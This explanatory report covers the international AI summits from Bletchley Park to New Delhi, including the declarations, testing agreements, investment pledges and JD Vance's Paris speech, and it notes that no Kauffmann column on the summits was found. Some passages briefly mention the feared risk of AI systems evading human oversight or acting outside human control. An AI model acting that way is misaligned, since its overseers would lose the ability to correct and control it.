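# Sylvie Kauffmann's commentary on the Bletchley and Paris AI summits

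## Who is Sylvie Kauffmann, and what did the Bletchley Park summit set out to do?

Sylvie Kauffmann (born in Marseille in 1955) is a French journalist who writes a column on international affairs for the Paris daily Le Monde. At the international AI summits, governments, companies and researchers discuss how to manage artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. France and India co-chaired the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026.

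A common account is that the series began with AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and then turned towards investment and competition. Collins, in *What happened at the AI summit in Paris*, pointed to the change of title from "Safety" to "Action". Commentators disagree about how far each host built on the previous summit. The French report EGE (2026) presents Paris as a direct continuation of Bletchley and Seoul, while Santucci, in *Paris AI Action Summit*, regretted that the major countries had shown no will to acknowledge the legacy of the earlier meetings.

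### Kauffmann's career and columns

Kauffmann joined the news agency Agence France-Presse in 1979 and reported for it from London, Warsaw, Nouméa and Moscow. She moved to Le Monde in 1988 as its Moscow correspondent. A year later she began covering Central and Eastern Europe for the paper, reporting on the fall of the Berlin Wall and on how the new democracies converted to market economies. From 1993 she worked in the United States, first in Washington and then, from 1996 to 2001, as New York bureau chief. She went back to New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and won a prize for her articles on their aftermath. She was later posted to Latin America and Singapore, and worked as an editor in Paris for several years between the two postings.

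Le Monde made Kauffmann its editor-in-chief in January 2010, the first woman to hold the post. While she was editor-in-chief, the paper worked with The New York Times, The Guardian and El País on the WikiLeaks documents. She stood for the higher post of director in 2011 with the newsroom's support, but the owners chose another candidate, and she gave up the editorship soon afterwards.

She stayed at the paper as an editor and writer, and has also written for The New York Times and the Financial Times. Wilson Center's *Sylvie Kauffmann*, a speaker's biography, says she writes a weekly column on global affairs. She regularly covers relations between Europe and the United States. In France-Amérique's *Trump Has Done Everything He Can to Weaken the E.U*, an interview from the 2020 election campaign, she accused Trump of trying to discredit the electoral process. She also has some experience of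 technology policy, having sat on the council of outside experts that Google convened in 2014 on the "right to be forgotten", which allows Europeans to have search engines remove certain links about them.

A search for her columns on the AI summits found no text, title or date, so her opinion of Bletchley remains unknown. She may well have written about it, since a meeting of governments on a strategic technology falls within her usual subject. She is one of Le Monde's editorial writers, according to the biography *Sylvie Kauffmann* on the Transatlantic Leadership Network's website, but the paper's editorials are unsigned and express its position, so they can't be taken as evidence of hers.

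### Why the British government chose frontier AI

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023 during a visit to Washington. ChatGPT had been public for about six months. In March, thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

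Sunak's government limited the meeting to two kinds of danger from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. One was misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

Sunak explained the choice in a speech in London a week before the summit. He argued that the only people testing the safety of the most advanced models were the companies that built them. Those companies had commercial reasons to move fast and did not always understand what their models could do, so the public could not rely on them to mark "their own homework". Only governments could properly assess risks to national security, he said, and for that they needed their own experts and access to the models. He called losing control of AI an unlikely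 and extreme case, and told his audience not to lose sleep over it. He also declined to rush into regulation, because he argued that a government cannot write sensible laws for something it does not yet understand.

National ambition also played a part. Sunak had told technology companies in June that he wanted Britain to become the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. Britain had a large research base but no technology industry the size of America's, and it hoped to lead in safety, the subject of the summit.

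According to csactu.fr's *Britain* (2023), the organisers picked only about a hundred politicians, company heads and experts to attend the summit. They included Kamala Harris, then vice-president of the United States; Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister; and Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission.

### The Bletchley Declaration

On the summit's first day, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration. L'Économiste maghrébin, a Tunisian business magazine, highlighted the signatures of the EU, the United States and China, and the declaration's aim of a "new global effort" to understand and manage AI's potential risks.

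The signatories began with the benefits they expected from AI in fields such as health, education and clean energy. They then singled out frontier models, which they judged could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. They were concerned because, they said, developers do not fully understand these models' capabilities, which makes the models hard to predict and to keep in line with human intentions. They worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, an article in the French newsletter cafetech, counted 18 mentions of risks in the text, but it misdates the summit to June 2023, when Sunak announced it.

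The governments agreed on a programme with two parts:

- to identify the safety risks they share and build a common scientific understanding of them;
- to develop national policies in proportion to those risks, including more transparency from developers, better methods of evaluation and testing, and more expertise within the state.

They accepted that national approaches might differ, and assigned developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems. The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, and binds no one. It sets no threshold at which a company must stop, provides for no inspections or penalties, and leaves each government free to regulate as much or as little as it likes.

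The summit's practical value lay in the work that followed. The participating countries backed an international scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body whose technical staff would examine models. South Korea and France agreed to host the next meetings.

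### The testing agreement and the place of China

On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the French start-up Mistral. The group reached a separate understanding that governments should take part in testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. Until then the developers had largely decided for themselves what to test and whom to give access.

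The understanding was voluntary, so testing depended on each company's consent. It gave no government a right to see a model, set no deadline for access and did not oblige a company to hold back a model that did badly in tests. Progress was slow at first. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading laboratories had not yet given the British institute access to models before release. The understanding did later lead to real tests. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had carried out before the model's release.

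China did not join this agreement, although it had signed the declaration the day before. Sunak had invited China against the advice of some in his own party, including his predecessor Liz Truss. He argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. China had some of the few companies outside the United States able to build advanced models, and safety rules that excluded it would have given its competitors a reason to ignore them. The G7 group of rich democracies was already working on a code of conduct for AI developers, but China is not a member.

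China's presence was more notable because Washington had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to the country a year earlier and had tightened those controls only two weeks before the summit. The Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared the opening session with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Wu insisted in his speech that all countries, whatever their size, have an equal right to develop and use AI. China's signature showed that the two rivals could agree on how to describe a danger. The smaller gathering on the second day showed the limit of that agreement, since testing a model for national security risks requires trust that neither side had in the other.

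### Criticism at the time

Many critics thought Sunak had focused on the wrong dangers. Two days before the summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, sent him an open letter calling the event a missed opportunity. They argued that it gave a few large companies a privileged place and shut out the workers and communities AI already affected, for instance when an algorithm dismissed an employee or a biased system profiled a suspect. Critics also argued that the emphasis on distant catastrophe suited the companies because it drew attention away from products they were already selling.

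Harris made a related point in a speech in London on the summit's first day. She accepted that AI might endanger humanity as a whole, but argued that the threat was already existential for people it was harming, such as a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit images.

The organisers had anticipated the objection. They wrote in their introduction to the summit that they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, and that other national and international bodies were already dealing with these. They argued that frontier AI needed its own meeting because its capabilities were advancing fastest and governments understood them least. One of the first day's round tables covered the effects of frontier AI on society, including elections, crime and inequality, and the declaration mentioned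 fairness, privacy and bias. This answers the charge that the summit ignored present harms, but does less to answer the complaint about who was in the room. The summit's main practical results, the institutes and the testing agreement, also concerned the most advanced models rather than the ordinary software that the letter's signatories had in mind.

Other observers doubted that the meeting had decided anything. The Quebec news site Pieuvre.ca asked whether the participants had just put decisions off while the technology advanced rapidly. It quoted Matthew Sparkes of New Scientist, who expected any legislation to struggle to catch up with AI. Sparkes was one of the few journalists with access to the site, but he had no chance to meet the delegates. The doubt was fair with regard to legislation, but Sunak had never promised any. Seven months later, in *Les risques de l'IA*, a study for the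 French foreign-policy institute Ifri, Pajot (2024) still treated the British-led summits as a first response whose effect nobody could yet judge.

By then France was preparing its own summit and wanted to tell a different story about AI from the British one. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, Pouget (2024) saw an opportunity for France to do this, but thought its government had not yet worked out what that story was.

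## What happened at the Paris summit, and how does Kauffmann read it?

Kauffmann's reading of the AI Action Summit is unknown because no column by her about it has been found. Her columns from the month of the summit dealt with the break between Europe and Donald Trump, who had returned to the White House on 20 January 2025. The same dispute was evident at the summit, where France and the European Union announced large investments, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement.

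### Kauffmann's columns in February 2025

Kauffmann's column closest to the subject, *Faut-il traiter les Etats-Unis non plus comme un concurrent* (2025), appeared in Le Monde on 5 February, five days before the summit opened. She argued that American disregard for Europe began before Trump and that his return had made it impossible to deny. She did not discuss AI or the summit.

Kauffmann starts with a meeting in Washington in March 2024, when Joe Biden was president. American officials listed possible participants in future talks on Ukraine for a small group of European experts. They mentioned Russians, Americans, Ukrainians and perhaps Chinese, but no Europeans, and did not seem to realise that this might offend their guests, who let it pass. Kauffmann does not name anyone who attended or explain how she learned of the meeting.

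In her account, Europe had put up with other slights from Biden. She calls Aukus, his defence pact with Australia and Britain, a stab in the back for France. He left Afghanistan without consulting the European forces there, and his Inflation Reduction Act, a large subsidy programme, drew European industry to the United States. She also credits him for American aid to Ukraine, without which she believes Russia would have swallowed the country.

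Kauffmann considers Trump worse because he works by the law of the strongest. Her main evidence is his designs on Greenland, which is part of the kingdom of Denmark, a NATO ally. Europeans told themselves he was not mad enough to try, until he had a stormy phone call with the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen.

The question in the headline is whether Europe should treat the United States as an adversary and no longer as a competitor. Kauffmann took it from Olivier Schmitt, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark. Schmitt had asked in a lecture at the Sorbonne on 3 February whether NATO was becoming a Warsaw Pact, the Cold War alliance in which the Soviet Union imposed its will on the other members. Kauffmann calls the question dizzying and leaves it unanswered. She writes that few European leaders are ready even to consider it, least of all in countries such as Poland that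 see America as their liberator. She agrees with the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, that Trump is a test of European solidarity, and she expects his treatment of Ukraine to be a harder test.

Two of her remarks are loosely related to the politics of the summit. She describes Europeans' disbelief at the triumphal parade of a new oligarchy of "tech bros", the technology magnates around Trump. She also mocks Britain for clinging to an imaginary "special relationship" with America, citing Peter Mandelson, then about to become ambassador in Washington, who had told Fox News that he was wrong to have called Trump a bully and a danger. Neither remark is about AI policy, and the column does not mention Vance or the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

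Kauffmann's Financial Times column of 11 February, the summit's second day, was about the European fear that Trump and Vladimir Putin would settle Ukraine's future without Europe. None of the headlines on her columns for the paper between August 2024 and November 2025 refers to AI. The summary printed with her 18 March column presents Macron's campaign for strategic autonomy, or a Europe that can act without depending on others, as vindicated at last. Macron often applies that idea to technology as well as defence, but the summary does not show whether Kauffmann did so.

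### Macron's €109 billion

On 9 February, the eve of the summit, Macron announced on France 2 television that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France "in the coming years". He called this France's equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX had announced in January with Trump's backing.

Most of the French money was for data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. Piquard (2025), in *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*, listed the main pledges for Le Monde:

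- The United Arab Emirates promised €30–50 billion for a data-centre campus, which a French-Emirati consortium including MGX would develop.
- Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, promised €20 billion by 2030, notably for a very large data centre at Cambrai in northern France.
- Bpifrance, the state investment bank, promised €10 billion by 2029.
- Iliad, a French telecoms group, promised €3 billion, of which €2.5 billion was for its data centres.
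- Mistral planned to spend several billion euros on a data centre of its own south of Paris.

Stargate was more than four times as large as the French total. Macron's comparison was defensible relative to population, since the sums come to about €1,600 for each person in France and €1,400 for each American. But Stargate was one venture with a four-year plan, while Macron had added up separate promises with different end dates. The Emirati pledge, which was a range, made up between a quarter and nearly half of his total, and the partners had not yet announced a site. Apart from Bpifrance's contribution, little of the money came from the French state.

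Macron based his case for building data centres in France on its electricity supply. Nuclear power makes that supply low-carbon, and the country produces more than it uses, so he argued that the data centres would be clean and would not take power from households. At the summit he answered Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". Piquard was less sure, because clusters of data centres were already straining local grids around Paris and Marseille, and electric cars and new factories would compete for the same power. He also pointed out that so much building could blur another of the summit's messages, that AI should be "sustainable" or "frugal".

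### The European Commission's €200 billion

On 11 February, von der Leyen announced a larger Commission plan, InvestAI, which aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI across the European Union. It included €20 billion for four "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, where European companies and researchers could train very large models.

Private investors accounted for €150 billion of the total. They had said they would set this money aside over five years under the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business campaign launched at the summit the day before. According to The Irish Times' *Europe tries to close the large gap* (2025), more than 60 companies had joined the initiative, including Airbus, Siemens, Volkswagen, Spotify and Mistral.

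The other €50 billion was to be public money, but the Commission had no new fund of that size. It planned to take its first contributions from existing EU programmes for research, digital technology and investment, and it invited member states to add to them, for instance from the EU money they receive for regional development. The €200 billion was therefore mainly a target for spending by others, and little of it was new public money.

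Politicians and executives hoped that the investment would help Europe catch up with the United States and China. The Irish Times expected business groups to use the same argument to seek weaker EU rules on technology. Von der Leyen gave them some encouragement in her speech by promising to cut red tape, but she also defended the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems and general-purpose models, on the grounds that it replaced 27 national sets of rules with one.

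### Vance's speech

Vance spoke at the closing session on 11 February. It was his first speech on the international stage, according to the introduction to Nelson in *Three Fallacies*. He began by saying that he had not come to discuss AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but "AI opportunity". GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) treated that phrase as the key to the speech.

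Vance argued that governments were being too cautious about a technology that would make people "more productive, more prosperous, and more free", a line The Free Press highlighted. He wanted governments to concentrate on the opportunity, though he did not claim that every safety concern was groundless. He was also suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules, since such rules can protect them from smaller competitors. Some critics of Bletchley had distrusted the companies too, but they wanted tighter rules on existing products, whereas Vance wanted less regulation overall.

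Vance then said the Trump administration's first aim was for American AI to remain "the gold standard worldwide" and for America to be the partner that other countries and businesses choose, as Fox Business' *France, Europe attempt to flex tech muscles at Paris AI summit* (2025) reported. He said the United States already had every part of the industry, from chip design to finished applications, and that the most powerful systems would be built there with American chips. He also said he wanted to work with other countries, but in the partnership he described, they would adopt American technology.

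He then turned to regulation, warning that too much of it could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He wanted international rules that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it", and he asked Europeans in particular to show more optimism. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges large online platforms to deal with illegal content and assess the risks their services create. He also criticised the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, whose costs he said were especially hard on small firms. Both laws are older than the AI Act and neither is specifically about AI, so his complaint was about European control over American technology companies in general. He warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening that control.

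Vance's third aim was to keep AI free of "ideological bias" and prevent governments from using it for censorship. His example was an AI system that had portrayed George Washington as black. He also objected to governments deciding what counts as misinformation, another criticism of the Digital Services Act. Lastly, he promised that AI would create jobs and that American workers would share in the gains.

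Vance's warning about authoritarian states was aimed at China, though he did not name it. He said that such governments had used AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance and to spread propaganda abroad. He warned that countries that bought their cheap, subsidised equipment would be handing control of their information systems to a foreign master. The price of Chinese AI was being widely discussed that winter because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled leading American ones and, it said, had cost far less to train.

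Worldcrunch linked the warning to Macron, who had said the day before that he wanted to work on AI with everyone, including China. At Macron's dinner for the leaders that evening, Vance had left just before the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, began to speak. The US administration was asking European governments to choose a side in AI while also threatening their laws.

### The Paris statement

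The summit's joint text is called the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. It binds no one. The signatories agreed on six priorities:

- to make AI more widely accessible, so as to narrow the digital gap between countries;
- to ensure that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- to encourage innovation while avoiding the concentration of the market in a few companies;
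- to steer the use of AI at work so that it benefits workers and growth;
- to make AI sustainable for people and the environment;
- to strengthen international cooperation on how to govern it.

Alongside these aims, the signatories launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on employment. They also supported work with the International Energy Agency on how much power AI uses.

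Safety takes up little of the summit statement. The governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no new commitments on testing frontier models. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) counted 799 words in the statement and found more about economic opportunity than about safety. It called aims such as making AI "trustworthy" hazy compared with the testing promises companies had made at the earlier summits.

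About 60 governments and organisations signed. Santucci counts 61 countries, but the published list includes the European Union and the African Union Commission, which are not countries. India, Germany, Japan and Canada signed, as did many African and Latin American states that had not been at Bletchley.

China also signed, as it had at Bletchley. The Paris text suited it better in some ways, because it gave priority to wider access to AI, which China had called for at Bletchley, and recognised the work of the United Nations, where China has more influence than in the G7. Signing also committed China to little, since the statement did not require it to open its models to foreign testers or restrict the state's use of them.

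### Why the United States refused

Vance did not explain in his speech why his government would not sign. The best clue comes from the negotiations. A draft leaked before the summit ended, and *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, describes it as vague, with only the slightest reference to the aims of Bletchley. The article also cites a report in The Times that the Americans had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations.

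The final text leaves out existential risk, which France had shown little interest in including. It keeps the other two subjects and even mentions sustainability in its title. If The Times was right, the United States refused a statement that still contained two subjects it had asked the hosts to remove.

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at Ifri, also thought the wording was the obstacle. She had expected the refusal because "inclusive and sustainable AI" was not among the Trump administration's priorities, and she said the heads of the big technology companies were pushing the administration in an anti-regulation and anti-European direction. Her explanation fits the evidence better than Vance's complaint about excessive regulation, since the statement imposed no regulations. Trump had also revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, so the refusal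 in Paris was consistent with his domestic policy.

### Why Britain refused

The British government gave different reasons. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* quotes its comment that the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The government said it agreed with much of the text, and it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the American lead and said it did not know the American reasons.

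Many observers doubted this account. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, found it hard to tell which parts of the statement the government disagreed with. De Roucy-Rochegonde considered the British refusal more surprising than the American one, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had organised, took roughly the same approach. Britain had signed that declaration even though it was also vague about global governance.

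Britain also had reasons to avoid annoying Trump. He announced tariffs on steel and aluminium on the summit's first day, and the British government hoped for gentler treatment than the EU. The British AI Safety Institute depended on American companies for voluntary access to their models, and a Labour member of parliament told The Guardian that Britain had little choice but to follow the United States. International Intrigue's *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance*, a newsletter published during the talks, reported a rumour that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had stayed away to keep out of a transatlantic quarrel. His technology secretary, Peter Kyle, went in his place.

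None of this proves that the official reasons were false. The Paris statement contains very little about national security, whereas the Bletchley Declaration had covered cyberattacks and biotechnology. Three days after the summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and threats to national security. The new name matched the concern his government had expressed in Paris and dropped the word "safety", which Vance had made a point of rejecting.

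## Did the summits really move from safety to investment and competition?

The official meetings did move away from safety, largely toward investment and national rivalry. But the agenda began to widen before Trump's election, and technical work on safety continued outside the summits. No later column by Kauffmann on the summits or on competition in AI has been found.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | United States | China | Main new step on safety |
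|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Scientific report and voluntary testing of models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Companies' promises to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Did not sign | Signed | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Voluntary sharing of tools and tests |

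### The Seoul commitments

South Korea dropped the word "safety" from the title nine months before Paris, calling its meeting the AI Seoul Summit. As Pouget noted, it also made innovation and inclusion central themes alongside safety. Yet Seoul produced the most detailed safety promises of the series. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu AI.

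Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out:

- how it would assess whether a model posed severe risks;
- the threshold at which it would consider such a risk intolerable;
- what it would do to keep the risk below that threshold.

If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it was not to develop or release the model. The Bletchley testing agreement had contained no such requirement. But the companies chose their own thresholds, and no outside body could enforce them.

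Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon or evading human oversight. They planned to discuss the results in Paris.

### How Paris treated safety

France did not follow up this work in the official programme. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called Paris a significant change of narrative. She took "action" in the summit's name to mean the adoption of AI. France also made the summit larger, bringing in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. Caroli thought this made agreement much harder but helped France attract investors.

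Many of the companies had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. According to CSIS, none presented its framework at the Paris summit, and they used the stage to show new products instead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk who wrote about the summit for RUSI, recalled that in hotels around the city, participants hastily arranged presentations on company frameworks and security threats. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that the organisers had pushed the new international scientific report on AI safety into a back room, and that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction".

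The leaked draft of the joint statement, published in Transformer's *Leaked*, was dated 30 January, twelve days before Vance spoke. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AI Safety Institute, found nothing concrete in it about technical research or government testing. Vance's speech therefore cannot explain the omission, although Trump had already taken office when the draft was written, and American negotiators may have influenced it.

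Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement that Anthropic published at its close. He predicted that AI systems would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on three subjects:

- keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states in AI, partly through control of the supply of chips;
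- the security risks of advanced AI, from weapons to systems that act outside human control;
- the disruption that AI could bring to jobs and the economy.

On the second subject, he asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities, including through outside evaluators. Competition came first on his list, though critics of Paris often cite his statement as a defence of safety against competition. He wanted democratic countries both to win the race and to manage its dangers. Anthropic would also gain from some of what he asked for, since limits on chips hold back its Chinese rivals.

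### France's aims before Trump's election

By July 2024, four months before Trump won the presidency, France had given extreme risks a lower priority, according to Pouget, who was then at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. She traced the French position to a dispute over who would control the AI industry.

In March 2024 a commission appointed by the French government and co-chaired by Bouverot had published a report on AI policy. The commission largely treated the extreme risks as hype, and suggested that established companies, most of them American, could use those risks to justify rules that kept newcomers out. It also criticized an order by Biden that made American computing providers report foreign customers who trained powerful models, which it saw as a way to slow foreign developers, spy on them and reinforce American domination.

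France had acted on similar concerns in the EU. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the most general AI models, and Pouget writes that France almost sank the AI Act. This is hard to reconcile with EGE's description of the Paris summit as part of France's active support for the Act. Macron's speech in Paris also does little to support that description. CSIS points out that he defined the European model by its protection of intellectual property, creativity and children, and left out the fundamental rights and safety on which the EU had built the law.

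Pouget thought the French aims were more than a cover for investment. Macron had promoted open AI development since at least 2018, and many countries feared missing the benefits of AI more than they feared its dangers. But Pouget warned that France had to show it was not simply protecting its own companies, and that denying the risks would antagonise its allies. He advised France to offer its own plan for dealing with the risks.

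Events in January 2025 then made the competition more urgent. Kritik Bakış's *The 15 days that upended Macron’s vision for European AI* (2025) describes French technology executives shaken by the Stargate announcement and DeepSeek's new model. Trump's return also removed the American support that had helped Britain put frontier risks on the agenda. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and others had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. The likeliest explanation is that France had chosen a different subject for its own reasons, and that the change of government in Washington left nobody powerful enough to restore the old one.

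### The case for a wider agenda

Some observers thought Paris was right to move away from Bletchley's focus on risk. An article published by eTrade for all, a United Nations-led partnership on digital trade, judged the summit a success because it turned the debate towards innovation and the public good. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also welcomed the move away from existential threats, but they considered the meeting a missed opportunity for global governance.

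The record supports part of this view. Axios reported that the Paris summit covered climate, income inequality and bias, and that many poorer countries signed its statement. France and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects, with an initial $400 million. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, argued that the environmental cost of AI had become a permanent part of international politics. They run AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies how automated systems affect society and had little sympathy with the technology companies at the summit.

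An account that mentions only investment and competition leaves all of this out, but the money did attract the most attention. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* called the summit a successful fundraiser and compared its broad format to the annual United Nations climate conferences. The public-interest foundation's budget was also tiny compared with the €109 billion Macron announced for France.

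A wider agenda did not require France to drop the earlier work. South Korea had added innovation and inclusion to its summit's agenda and still obtained new safety promises. But Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in RUSI that a summit covering growth, social harms and extreme risks together would produce weak results on all of them, and that safety needed separate talks among technical and security experts. He also thought the United States would accept a narrow focus on the most advanced models more readily than broad regulation.

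### Safety work outside the summits

Much of the work begun at Bletchley survived. Bengio's group published the first full International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025. Nearly 100 experts reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI, including its possible use in catastrophic attacks and the danger of losing control of it. The group published a second report in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

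Government testing also continued, but under different names. CSIS reported rumours in Paris that the American AI Safety Institute would follow the British one in dropping the word "safety", and in June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Three months later, OpenAI and Anthropic described how experts from both institutes had found weaknesses in their safeguards. China had meanwhile set up its own counterpart, though Caroli said it did not work in quite the same way.

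These examples show that safety dropped off the leaders' programme before it lost its staff or its research. The same happened in the G7. In 2023 its members drew up a voluntary code that asked developers to test for biological threats and invest in cybersecurity. Their June 2025 statement on AI and prosperity dealt almost entirely with benefits, and Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, saw it as part of a broader change among liberal democracies. Scientists could still describe the risks, but they needed governments to decide what level of risk was unacceptable, and the Paris summit had been the opportunity to do so.

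### Was Vance right about regulation?

If regulation was holding Europe back, as Vance argued, the move away from safety rules may have been sensible. Good evidence supports his complaint about the EU's privacy law. The economist Rebecca Janssen and her colleagues studied apps in Google's store and estimated in 2022 that the law had driven out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, but the finding fits his claim that the costs fall hard on small developers.

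His argument is weaker for frontier AI. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, six months after he spoke. Fear of future rules may have discouraged some investors, but the rules themselves cannot have caused Europe's existing lag in chips, computing power and capital. Investors also promised large sums in Paris when the Act was already law.

Researchers in Europe and elsewhere disputed the choice he presented between rules and growth. *Regulate or stagnate* (2025), from the European Council on Foreign Relations, blamed the lack of common rules and urged Europe to set the standard. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that the EU keep rigorous rules and combine them with public investment in infrastructure and support for European companies. It also called for clearer criteria for AI with both civilian and military uses, since vague rules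 impose costs without necessarily making anyone safer.

The European Commission nevertheless moved some way towards Vance's position. In the week of his speech it announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but left the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models in force.

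### New Delhi, February 2026

India held its AI Impact Summit on 16–20 February 2026. EGE compares India's purpose with France's, since New Delhi also hoped to become a global centre of AI. Investment was prominent again. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said infrastructure pledges had passed $250 billion.

Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, including China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris. The text was voluntary and focused on spreading the benefits of AI, with plans to widen access to the technology, train workers and connect scientific institutions. Though the United States endorsed the declaration, Michael Kratsios, the head of its delegation, told the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI".

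Safety returned as one of seven themes. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and supported a shared collection of tools and tests for developers, but they did not revive the Seoul plan for common risk thresholds. Leading companies made new promises about publishing anonymous data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. The data could help governments track the economic changes that Amodei had wanted the summit to discuss, but the promises did nothing to enforce the safety plans he had also raised.

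### The return of regulation in 2026

In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford wrote that the mood had shifted and predicted that it would shift again. By the end of 2026 he was partly right, though the change came more from national governments and the EU than from the summits.

Safety and competition came up together at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that Amodei proposed cooperation on access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a group. Quartz (2026) reported that nothing concrete came of the discussion, and that export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had taken effect days earlier. Washington was now restricting advanced models as well as promoting them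 abroad.

The EU went further on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in Europe and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had faced no legal penalty for breaking them.

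Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to a Transformer survey of the bills that month. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a draft called the SAFE AI Act with a single Republican backer, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.
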